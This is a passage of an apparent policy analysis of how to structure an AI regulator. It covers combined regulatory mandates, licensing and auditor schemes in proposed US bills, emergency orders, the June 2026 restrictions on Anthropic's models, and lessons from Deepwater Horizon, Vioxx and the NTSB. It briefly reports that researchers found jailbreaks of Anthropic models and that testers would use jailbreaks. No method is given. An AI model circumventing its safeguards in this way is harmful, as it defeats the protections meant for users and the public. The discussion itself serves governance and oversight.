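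| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The combined agencies scored about 24 per cent lower than the pure regulators and 15 per cent lower than the non-regulators. (A review from the Cato Institute gives 32 and 17 per cent, which is how much higher the other two groups scored.) The combined agencies scored 9 points lower than the two comparison groups taken together. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap grew to 9.5 points when Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and political leaning, and was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

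The common belief that combined regulators do worse has some support, but the reason is less clear. These agencies' regulatory programmes scored 49.0 on average and their other programmes 48.2, which suggests that the agencies did not sacrifice regulation to their other work. Confusion about goals explained only part of the performance gap. Having several functions does not explain it by itself either, because most other combinations, such as grants with loans, carried no significant penalty.

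The equal scores are weaker evidence against the multitask model than they might seem, because the budget office scored progress on stated goals that someone had found a way to assess. The model predicts that an agency will neglect work that nobody measures, and the scores would probably not reflect that neglect. But the model doesn't explain why combined agencies should also do badly on measured work.

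The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes only eleven pure regulators, and the scores favoured agencies with a conservative reputation, though Carrigan controlled for this. Legislatures may also combine functions in unusually difficult policy areas, where any agency would struggle. The 9-point gap is a reason to be wary of combining regulation with other work, but a legislature can't use it to predict how much a particular agency would improve after a split.

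### Was the combined mandate to blame for the oil spill?

Carrigan doubts the usual explanation of Deepwater Horizon, that the service neglected safety because it wanted revenue. The revenue division, which worked mainly from an office near Denver, had little to do with the offshore division, which worked mainly from the Gulf coast. In 2008 Louisiana had 69 per cent of the service's engineers and investigators but only 0.4 per cent of its accounting and budget staff.

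This separation was deliberate. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey had used the same regional offices to collect royalties and oversee drilling, and its scientists had handled the royalties badly. An independent commission estimated that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The founders of MMS therefore gave revenue collection its own specialists and offices. Because of this separation, the two divisions later had trouble sharing data.

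By contrast, the service had closely joined leasing and safety. Before 1982 two agencies shared the offshore work, which led to delays and disputes over jurisdiction. Putting leasing and safety in one division solved much of that, but it also meant the people responsible for safety worked closely with colleagues whose job was to get oil companies drilling. Carrigan accepts that this made it possible for development to crowd out safety, but he thinks the main pressure for development came from politicians and the public, who wanted more domestic oil.

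This seems right about revenue, but the combined mandate may still be partly to blame. According to a review of the book from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, the political pressure worked largely because the service had linked leasing and safety so tightly. A separate safety bureau might have resisted longer, or at least made its objections easier to hear.

Some of the service's problems had little to do with its mandate. Inspectors at its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from offshore companies. One employee told investigators that almost all the inspectors had previously worked for oil companies on the same platforms. If a new bureau hired the same people, they would still have friends at the companies they inspected.

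Carrigan describes a cycle in which governments merge agencies to improve coordination, split them after a failure, and may merge them again when the coordination problems return. In its split, Salazar's department could move the revenue office quickly because the office was already largely self-contained, but it warned that leasing and safety would take longer because their work was "tightly interconnected".

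### Reasons to keep the jobs together

Shared expertise is probably the best reason to keep an AI regulator's jobs in one agency. An engineer who can judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack can also help write the standard and advise on the licence. In 2010 Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, made a similar argument for letting the American central bank continue to supervise commercial banks. He argued that it already had the knowledge, and that contact with the banks gave it information it needed for its other work.

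One agency can also keep one file on each company. Suppose a developer reports a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in March and asks to release a more dangerous model in April. A licensing officer with access to the incident report would know to ask whether the company had fixed its security. If another agency held the report, the officer might not learn about the theft before deciding on the release.

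Putting everyone in the same agency does not guarantee that they share information. When oil companies corrected their production figures, offshore staff at the US Minerals Management Service did not tell the revenue staff, who might not check the royalties until years later. An AI regulator would need one database that its divisions all use, and a clear duty to update it.

Separate agencies can also focus too narrowly on one goal. A bank regulator that thinks only about solvency may tolerate unfair treatment of customers, and a consumer regulator may pay too little attention to whether the bank survives. Hyman and Kovacic point out that someone must eventually settle conflicts between such goals, and the head of a single agency can do it without involving an outside body. They also warn that splitting an agency can make capture easier, because the narrower body may hear from fewer kinds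 of interest group.

But some overlap between agencies is useful. Hyman and Kovacic compare it to the second engine on a Boeing 777, which can fly for hours on one engine. Having an AI testing institute repeat some of a licensing office's tests would cost more, but it might catch a mistake.

### Is a single AI agency a mistake?

Some critics would reject all of these designs because they think AI is too broad a subject for one regulator. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson make this case in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, written in 2023 when Congress was considering licensing. They argue that governments usually create an agency for its specialised expertise, and that the relevant expertise on AI is mostly about its uses. The road safety regulator understands cars and the FDA understands medical devices, and both can already order recalls of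 unsafe products. In their view, an agency responsible for every use of AI would need to know about nearly everything the government regulates, and would in effect become a "shadow legislator".

They also expect capture. Leading companies would help to design the first rules and could benefit if those rules raised their rivals' costs.

The argument about expertise is convincing against an agency that regulates every use of AI. It would make little sense to move the approval of a cancer-detection tool from the FDA to a new office with no expertise in cancer. But a frontier model is not tied to a particular use when its developer finishes training it. It may later write advertisements, help to diagnose patients and find software vulnerabilities, and no sector regulator is responsible for deciding whether it is too dangerous to release. Thierer and Chilson themselves accept that AI has a common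 core of technical knowledge and that gathering it in one place may have some advantage.

Timing also matters, because a recall can remove a faulty car from the road but can do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The AI Now Institute raises the possibility of a new agency adding to existing enforcement instead of replacing it, so the FDA would still handle medical tools.

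This reply works best for an agency with a narrow remit, but narrowing it makes the problem of capture worse. A regulator for frontier models alone would deal mainly with a handful of very rich companies, which also employ most of the people it would like to hire. Its supporters therefore have a good answer to the objection about expertise but not to the one about capture.

### An AI office inside a commerce ministry

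The main bills before Congress in December 2026 would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where Congress placed one of the FAA's forerunners in the early years of powered flight. But Hyman and Kovacic cite the department as an example of an incoherent mix of duties, which include patents, weather forecasting and fishing. They attribute its uneven performance to this shifting collection of jobs.

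The department also helps American companies sell their products abroad, which can conflict with regulating them. This conflict is probably more serious than the clutter. A Secretary of Commerce can announce a billion-dollar export deal, but cannot point to a catastrophe that an emergency order prevented. The Secretary's incentives are very similar to those of the official with a bonus for timely licences. The conflict would be sharpest under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would let the same Secretary decide whether to stop a model.

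Japan's nuclear safety agency was similarly part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted the nuclear industry. After the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, critics blamed this arrangement for weak oversight, and the government decided to move the regulator to the Environment Ministry. As with Deepwater Horizon, the reform does not prove that combining the two goals weakened oversight.

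Carrigan's account of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) suggests that separate offices and staff can protect one function from another within the same department. They offer less protection against a Secretary in charge of both. It would therefore help if the head of the AI office could publish a safety finding without the Secretary's permission and without losing the job for it. Senate confirmation, which the November revision of the FRONTIER Act would require, would make the head slightly more independent.

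Congress could also use Biber's idea of a second agency. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, might receive the same incident reports and have the right to demand a public explanation when Commerce declined to act. This would take officials' time and might slow urgent decisions, but it would make neglect easier to see. Moving the office to another department would be more disruptive and would not help much if the pressure to release models came from the President.

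### The EU AI Office as promoter and supervisor

The EU's AI Office, which has a little more than 125 staff, faces this conflict internally because it both promotes AI and works on its safety. According to the European Commission, its promotional work includes a strategy to speed up adoption, especially by smaller firms, and a programme called GenAI4EU that supports new applications in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector. The office can count the firms that adopt AI and the projects that receive money, but it has no comparable number for the harm that its safety unit prevents.

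Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the AI Office does much of its promotional work for European firms, while most of the frontier developers it supervises are American. It may therefore find it easier to be strict with OpenAI or Google than the commission did with the industry it had helped to create. A European developer such as Mistral might get gentler treatment, which would be risky and unfair to its competitors.

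The conflict could still arise with an American model. If European hospitals and manufacturers had built their products on it, ordering its withdrawal would reduce the adoption the office is supposed to encourage. The office would then have to weigh a visible loss to European users against a harm that might never happen.

Splitting the AI Office would have drawbacks, because the safety unit needs what the promotional units learn about how companies use AI. A less disruptive first step would be to keep adoption targets out of the safety unit's performance reviews and to publish the unit's recommendation whenever the Commission decides not to restrict a model. The Commission could still put adoption first, but outsiders could see that it had done so.

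## What would the licensing office decide, and by what steps?

The harm done by pressure to issue licences quickly depends on what the licences allow. A government can license the company that builds a model, the model itself, an activity such as a large training run, or the private auditor who checks the company. American proposals include all four.

### Four things to license

| What needs permission | Example | What the office would decide | What a refusal would stop |
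|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hawley's 2025 bill | Whether the company has taken part in government testing | All its releases |
| Model | MONITOR Act | Whether to approve this model's release | One release |
| Activity | ControlAI's plan | Whether a training run or data centre may go ahead | Work on a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Auditor | FRONTIER Act | Whether the auditor is independent and competent | The auditor's business, though the developer can hire another |

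An office that gives permission to developers can judge a company's conduct without ruling on each of its products. U.S. Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test. The programme is a way to gather evidence, and within 360 days of enactment the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements.

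People who want an "FDA for AI" usually prefer to license the model because it is the thing that could do the harm. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) includes a version of this, with permits based on private audits. The comparison with drugs is weaker on workload, because a drug company may sell the same molecule for decades, whereas AI developers release new versions every few months.

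ControlAI proposes licensing training runs because some of the danger comes before release. Thieves could steal the weights, or the developer could use a dangerous model internally. But the office would have to decide before anyone could test the model, so it could judge only the developer's plans and security, with the amount of computation as a rough guide to the risk.

The FRONTIER Act licenses auditors and lets developers release models without waiting for official approval. Obernolte said that regulation had to keep pace "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The drawback is that the government judges the auditors rather than the models themselves.

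### A licence from start to finish

Existing provisions show what most stages of a full licence could look like, though they come from several different schemes.

A developer planning a new model first has to work out whether it needs a licence. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, engineers can calculate before training starts whether the model will cross it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, would add a second condition, $100 million spent on training in the past year, and would have the regulator adjust the computing threshold as algorithms improve. The June executive order instead relies on a classified benchmark of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count. A benchmark tracks the danger more closely than computing power does, but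 the law firm Linklaters warned that developers may not know where the threshold lies. They can ask the government about a particular model, but that is little help to a company that has to decide what to build a year in advance.

The developer then files an application. Submitting the code, data and weights on Hawley's list would give examiners nearly everything they could want, but anyone who broke into the government's systems could then get the industry's most valuable secrets. The Congressional Research Service raised this risk even for the voluntary scheme in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

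Next the office tests the model. Hawley's bill would require testers to use jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) that match or exceed those expected in the real world, and to give the developer a formal report. They would need enough time to do this well. An early draft of the executive order had a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has a voluntary window of up to 30 days. This window comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, so it may end well before the public release.

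A licensing law also has to specify what happens if the office misses its deadline. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let models through unexamined when the office is overworked, while treating it as refusal would let the office block a model by doing nothing. The June order avoids this problem because, on paper, the developer can go ahead whatever the testers find.

Many decisions would be approvals with conditions. An office could limit a model to vetted customers, forbid certain uses, or require extra safeguards. It would then need to know whether the developer kept to the conditions and whether the risks had changed. ARI would require a quarterly report on how far the developer had automated its own AI research, and another report within four business days of a material change.

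Renewal is difficult because developers keep changing their models. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include publishing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Under that bill the developer would only have to publish a new report, but in a licensing system the office would have to review the licence again. The office would spend its time on trivial updates if the definition were too broad, but a definition that was too narrow could let a developer turn a chatbot into an autonomous hacking tool under the old approval.

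Before suspending a licence, the office would normally have to give the developer written notice and a chance to fix the violation. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, requires this unless the violation is wilful or waiting would endanger the public. If the licence were suspended, the developer could appeal within the agency and, usually, go to court.

### Licensing the auditors

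The FRONTIER Act's licensing process for IVOs is much more detailed than its rules for registering developers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an applicant's plan would have to cover its tests, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get developers to fix problems, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

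The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had spotted the flaw and proposed an adequate fix that the developer had failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it may also discourage people from setting them up, since one missed flaw could end the business.

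The bill partly makes up for this by shielding IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. ARI rejects such immunity where the public depends on the audit. In its plan, government examiners would do all the checking at first, because no healthy market of auditors exists. Private auditors would need separate accreditation for each area of risk, and the government would always judge for itself whether a developer's framework was adequate.

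The two plans also differ on who picks the auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its IVO. In the last phase of ARI's plan, each developer would have two auditors for each area of risk, and the government would choose one of the two. ARI's arrangement seems safer, since an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to please that developer.

The FRONTIER Act's assessments would also start late. They would become compulsory for the largest developers a year after the first IVO with spare capacity received its licence, and would never begin if no applicant qualified. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, compulsory assessments would begin about eighteen months after enactment at the earliest.

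The bill itself does not forbid the release of a model that fails its assessment. The government would need an emergency order to block the release. After a bad assessment, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of the response. The Under Secretary's rules would have to cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

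### Who could stop a model in an emergency?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before issuing an emergency order but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. It could cover the whole model or only particular users, purposes or means of access, and it would normally extend to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. Otherwise, a developer could train a near copy and release it under another name.

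The summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan emphasises the developer's right to a hearing and a court challenge, but the full text limits when a court may step in. Suppose the Secretary had served a provisional order on 12 June 2026, the date of the real restrictions on Anthropic. Anthropic would have had ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary another 30 to hold it and decide. The order could have lasted until 27 July. Until the Secretary replaced it with a final order, a court could have reviewed it only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary had let it lapse, a court would probably never have reviewed it on any other grounds.

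ARI's blueprint would bring in a judge much sooner. Its emergency orders would also take effect at once, and only senior officials in offices named by statute could issue them. But an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, so in the same example the government would have had to file by Monday afternoon. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, though only for a fixed period. To get the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

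Three days, which could include a weekend, is very little time to assemble technical evidence, but the government would only need to file a request by then, and the model would stay offline while the judge read it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a product for more than six weeks before having to defend the decision to anyone outside the department, which seems too long when the developer may be losing customers to rivals. It might work better to combine the FRONTIER Act's narrowly targeted restrictions with ARI's deadline for going to court.

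### What happened in June 2026

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June was supposed to create a voluntary system. It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could offer early access to their models and help the government choose trusted partners.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) reconstructs what led to the letter. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to jailbreak both models, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic received the letter within about 24 hours.

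Anthropic concluded that it could comply with the letter only by shutting both models down for everyone, although the letter did not order it to cut off American customers. This is why some accounts describe a ban on foreigners and others a complete withdrawal. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

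While the models were offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had shared the names of its first partners with the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

The request went further than the executive order, which provides for a period of government access before trusted partners receive a model but sets no waiting time between the partners' access and public release. The framework that might have set one did not exist yet. The administration reportedly finished it only in early August, according to the Center for American Progress.

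Congress did not fill the gap. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

### Was it licensing?

The Center for American Progress uses "licensing" to mean all these steps together. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so even a polite request from the same government carried an implicit threat. The centre worries most about favouritism. With secret criteria, an administration could give one party's national committee a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or approve a model from a company the president's family had invested in while delaying a rival's. These cases are hypothetical, but Anthropic did have reason to suspect hostility, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March after it sought limits on how its models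 could be used.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already asked whether the government might use the order's review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

The government has published little in its own defence, but it has a case. It had a report that people could get past the safeguards on models with exceptional hacking abilities, and a foreign intelligence service could have done a lot of damage while officials followed a slower procedure. Export law already covered sensitive technology. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had. So the export controls did not strictly contradict the order. The Center for American Progress says they did, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI agreed to the delay.

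The legal definition of a licence also supports the critics. Lutnick's letter required a licence by name, and the Administrative Procedure Act defines the term broadly enough to include an approval or any "other form of permission". The public evidence does not settle much about whether the government should have acted, because nobody outside has seen the technical findings. Rasser points out that the government needed a proper process even if its technical case was sound. Without one, it had to take one technology company's word over another's. He proposes a security review agency created by statute, with emergency powers designed for AI and protections against capture.

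### Legal limits on a licence

An agency can require a licence only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and it is unclear whether export law gave the Commerce Department that power here. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat showing certain technology to a foreigner as an export. But a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser points out that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority" available to the government.

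A new licensing statute would solve that problem, but the office would then have to follow the usual process for making rules. The FRONTIER Act would put all of the Under Secretary's regulations through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft and takes comments on it. This often takes more than a year, so the bill's 180-day deadline is ambitious. Outsiders would at least see the criteria and could point out that a test was useless or that a threshold missed an obvious danger, which they cannot do with a classified benchmark. The June order avoids the requirement because a voluntary framework binds nobody, but that argument gets weaker as refusing to take part gets riskier. Export controls avoid it too, since the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from notice and comment and from the usual route to judicial review.

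The First Amendment's protection of free speech could be a more serious obstacle. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or requiring the government's permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software without an export licence. The judges treated his source code as speech and the licence requirement as an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

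Courts have not settled whether the same reasoning protects AI models. Nobody reads a list of a trillion weights the way a person can read source code and learn from it. A licence to run a data centre or train a model looks like ordinary regulation of an industrial activity, and would probably be the easiest for the government to defend. A ban on publishing weights is more like Bernstein's case. A licence that depended on a model's political output would be the most vulnerable, and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly impose such a condition.

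If courts did treat a model as speech, the procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor had to go to court itself, quickly, and could hold up a film only briefly in the meantime. ARI's 72-hour rule fits that standard fairly well, but the FRONTIER Act's provisional order fits it badly because it can last 45 days and leaves the developer to challenge the government.

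### The case for registration

Registration avoids many of these difficulties. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would renew their disclosure statements every year or when their ownership changed, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of those that had filed. Officials would have no power to refuse a truthful statement, so they could not use refusals to favour a friend or punish a critic. The office also would not need to know exactly what makes a model safe, which is an advantage while tests for many dangers are still poor.

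California, New York and Illinois have also chosen lighter rules, with laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer in these states has to explain what it is doing about severe risks but does not have to wait for approval. The state can penalise it if the explanation proves false.

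Under registration, harm may occur before the office acts. Registration works best for models that a developer keeps on its own servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model when a problem appears. For most of these models, registration is probably enough when combined with audits and a well-designed emergency power. It works much less well when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since no later order can retrieve the copies. Requiring approval before release would be most useful in those cases, but also most exposed to a free speech challenge. A legislature that wanted such a licence would do best to limit it to a few specific dangers, publish the tests, and require the office to defend any refusal in court within days.

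## Should the people who write safety standards also grant licences?

If a licence depends on tests, somebody has to write them and decide when they are out of date. The licensing staff could do this, since they see how developers behave in practice, or a separate standards office could. The closest evidence comes from the FDA, where the office that approved drugs also decided what to do about those that turned out to be dangerous.

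### What a standards office does

A standards office starts by naming the risks developers must address. ARI's blueprint lists five: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; hacking; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. Congress would write these into the statute, so the regulator could add risks but not remove any of the five.

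The office then sets thresholds, the points at which a developer must act. ARI would have developers express these in terms of a model's behaviour or test results, subject to a federal minimum. The office might decide, for instance, that a developer needs stronger safeguards once its model can break into a certain kind of network unaided.

Small details in the tests matter a lot. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries, it will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, but with twenty independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A real attacker can usually try many times, but if the standard doesn't specify the number of attempts, the developer can choose one that makes the model look safer.

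Finally, the office revises all this as models change. Under ARI's plan, it would draw on developers' commitments, analysis by CAISI, independent research and the combined findings of examiners. It could relax a technical requirement only if this didn't reduce the public's margin of safety. This would stop developers from weakening their promises under commercial pressure, as they can now.

That rule works only if someone can measure the margin. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score too highly for the test to tell them apart, and evaluators often leave out the uncertainty in their results. A regulator that replaced a saturated test might struggle to show that the new one was at least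 as strict.

### Why the two offices would disagree

A licensing office wants to apply clear rules and finish its reviews. If the standards office learns that its test for biological risks misses a common jailbreak, it will want to change the test at once. But the licensing office may be halfway through six applications under the old test, and the developers will complain, with some justification, that the rules changed after they applied.

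The standards office can also set unreasonable requirements. If its staff never handle applications, they may write a test that takes three months to run, because somebody else has to deal with the delay.

A more serious conflict arises over models that already have a licence. A new standard may imply that an earlier approval was a mistake, which gives the official who signed it a motive to doubt the new evidence. Even an official who is neither corrupt nor friendly to industry can have this motive, because most people are slow to accept that they got an important decision wrong.

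### Separate, share or combine?

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and NIST, want to separate three functions from the start. One body would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", another would maintain shared testing infrastructure, and others would carry out the evaluations. They were responding to proposals for an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation. Under Google's version, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, but taking part would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, which would make the evaluation work much like a licence.

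The separation would extend to funding. AI companies could not pay for the specifications, but they would fund the common testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would evaluate the models. The proposal suggests pairing RAND, which has experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights. It compares companies that pay their own evaluators to banks that paid for credit ratings of their own bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

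This plan would make it harder for developers to use money to get an easy standard, but they could still influence standards through the testing tools they build. Evaluators tend to run tests that are cheap and ready to use. If the industry built excellent tools for testing hacking and poor ones for testing manipulation, the specifications might soon cover hacking well and manipulation badly.

ARI divides the work differently, into compliance and adequacy assurance. It regards compliance as a technical question, because the examiner compares a developer's conduct with a fixed, published document. The government could therefore share that work with accredited private auditors. But ARI would never let the government delegate judgments of adequacy, because those judgments help determine what the next standards should require.

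For example, suppose a developer promises to test each model for hacking ability before release. An auditor can confirm that it ran the test. A government examiner might then notice that the test contains only old software flaws, which the model has probably seen in training. If the federal standard allowed such a test, the examiner has found a fault in both the standard and the framework. The FRONTIER Act would leave private IVOs to judge whether the test is adequate, so the government might learn of the fault only from an auditor's report.

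ARI's plan allows for several agencies, but it would also let one regulator both write the standard and judge whether a framework meets it. Officials who wrote a standard may not see what is missing from it. ARI would partly address this by having two examiners assess the same developer once private auditors are available, with a review if their results differ markedly. The government would also keep doing some examinations for every type of risk, so that its staff could keep their skills and repeat an auditor's work.

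Others would keep the work in one team. In 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate a single agency that would issue licences and enforce safety standards. The best argument for this comes from drug regulation. Janet Woodcock, then a senior FDA official, objected that an independent safety office might cut medical experts off from the review of drugs already on sale, according to The Tan Sheet's *Drug Safety Review Needs Continued Input From OND Experts*. Similarly, a licensing officer who has watched ten developers run a test will know which instructions they misread and which they exploit, while a separate standards office might take a year to learn this.

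### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. After a trial pointed to cardiovascular risks, the FDA wanted to add a warning to the label, but the industry objected. The negotiations took more than a year, according to the article *Why are there deadly drugs?*. The information ended up in the label's less prominent "precautions" section.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a further study found a higher risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death. Millions of people had taken it. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had led a study of 1.39 million patients' records that found high doses tripled the risk of heart attacks. Senator Chuck Grassley said that FDA officials had "silenced" Graham weeks before the withdrawal, as reported in KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*.

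That November Graham told a Senate committee that the FDA could not protect the country against another Vioxx. "We are virtually defenseless," he said, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007). Sandra Kweder, the acting head of the office that approved new drugs, said at the same hearing that an independent safety office was worth considering, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004).

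The decision about Vioxx was harder than it sounded at the hearing. In February 2005 two panels of outside advisers agreed unanimously that Vioxx and two similar drugs raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. But most wanted to allow the drugs to be sold, with strong warnings and limits on advertising, because the benefits outweighed the risks for some patients.

### The quarrel inside the FDA

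The FDA already had a separate safety office when Merck withdrew Vioxx, but that office had little power. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared it with the approval office. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) gives these figures for the 2005 financial year:

| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
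| Role after approval | Decided whether to act | Advised the Office of New Drugs |

The safety office mostly answered questions that the approval office had asked. In 2004 its main surveillance division completed about 600 safety analyses. The approval office had requested 71 per cent of them, and the division had started only 7 per cent itself. Some of the division's staff told GAO that their reports disappeared into a "black hole", because nobody told them what became of their recommendations.

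The two offices also trusted different kinds of evidence, as the Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007) explains. The approval office employed mostly physicians, who relied on randomised trials. Because these trials assign patients to a drug by chance, researchers can usually attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. But trials are often short and often leave out older people and those with other illnesses. The safety office's epidemiologists worked with reports of side effects and the records of ordinary patients. These cover many more people, but those who take a drug may differ from those who don't. Approval staff often dismissed such data as "soft".

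An AI regulator could easily have the same quarrel. Its licensing staff would rely on controlled tests before release, while incident reports would come from messy situations in which a model, a user and other software had all played a part. The staff who ran the tests might not take the reports seriously enough.

The delay over Vioxx had other causes besides the FDA's structure. The agency had no explicit power to order a new warning, so it had to negotiate with Merck, and an independent safety office would have had to do the same. Deadlines tied to industry fees also pushed the approval office to concentrate on new applications.

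### What the Institute recommended, and what changed

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, to review the whole system. The Institute's committee reported in 2006. *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), the published report, recommends putting a member of the safety office on every team that reviews a new drug, and giving the safety and drug-review offices joint authority over safety action after approval. The committee also wanted Congress to set safety goals alongside the existing goals for speed.

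Some critics wanted a separate safety centre or even a new agency. The committee disagreed. Someone has to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits, and the people who reviewed the original trials know a great deal about both. The committee thought two organisations working in isolation would weigh them less well. But it accepted that Congress might have to restructure the agency if the milder reforms failed.

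In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies and risk-management plans, order safety changes to labels and fine companies that disobeyed. The reforms inside the agency were more modest. In June 2008 the two offices signed an agreement to contribute equally to safety decisions, a principle the FDA called "Equal Voice". GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) found that the approval office still had the final say in most cases.

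By late 2009 the FDA had transferred only one decision to the safety office, the approval of drugs' brand names before the drugs go on sale. It planned to transfer two more decisions, about certain safety studies, but had set no date. The safety office had grown from 114 to 193 staff since the 2008 financial year, and the approval office from 736 to 928. Safety staff told GAO that they now got replies to their reports, but most of those interviewed said the approval office's view still carried more weight. GAO interviewed only 52 people across both offices, so their answers may not be typical.

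The FDA therefore increased the safety office's resources without really trying joint authority. Its experience is weak evidence for either full separation or a single team, especially as the safety office monitored drugs and did not write the standards for approving them. But it suggests that separate staff are not enough if the people who granted an approval also decide whether to reopen it. In an AI agency, the head of standards should at least be able to force a review of a licence when a new test reveals a danger.

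### Accident investigation in aviation

American aviation has a more complete separation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, while the FAA writes the safety rules and certifies aircraft. Congress created the board in 1967 within the Department of Transportation and made it independent in 1975. Investigators may have to conclude that the regulator's rules contributed to a crash, and Congress decided that an agency doing this work had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies.

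The board's work after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows the value of this. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in the flight-control software. In 2019 the NTSB pointed out that the crews faced several alarms at once and did not react as Boeing expected. FAA guidance had allowed Boeing's assumption and gave no clear instructions on how to account for multiple alarms. A check of Boeing's compliance with the guidance could have missed the problem, because the guidance itself was inadequate.

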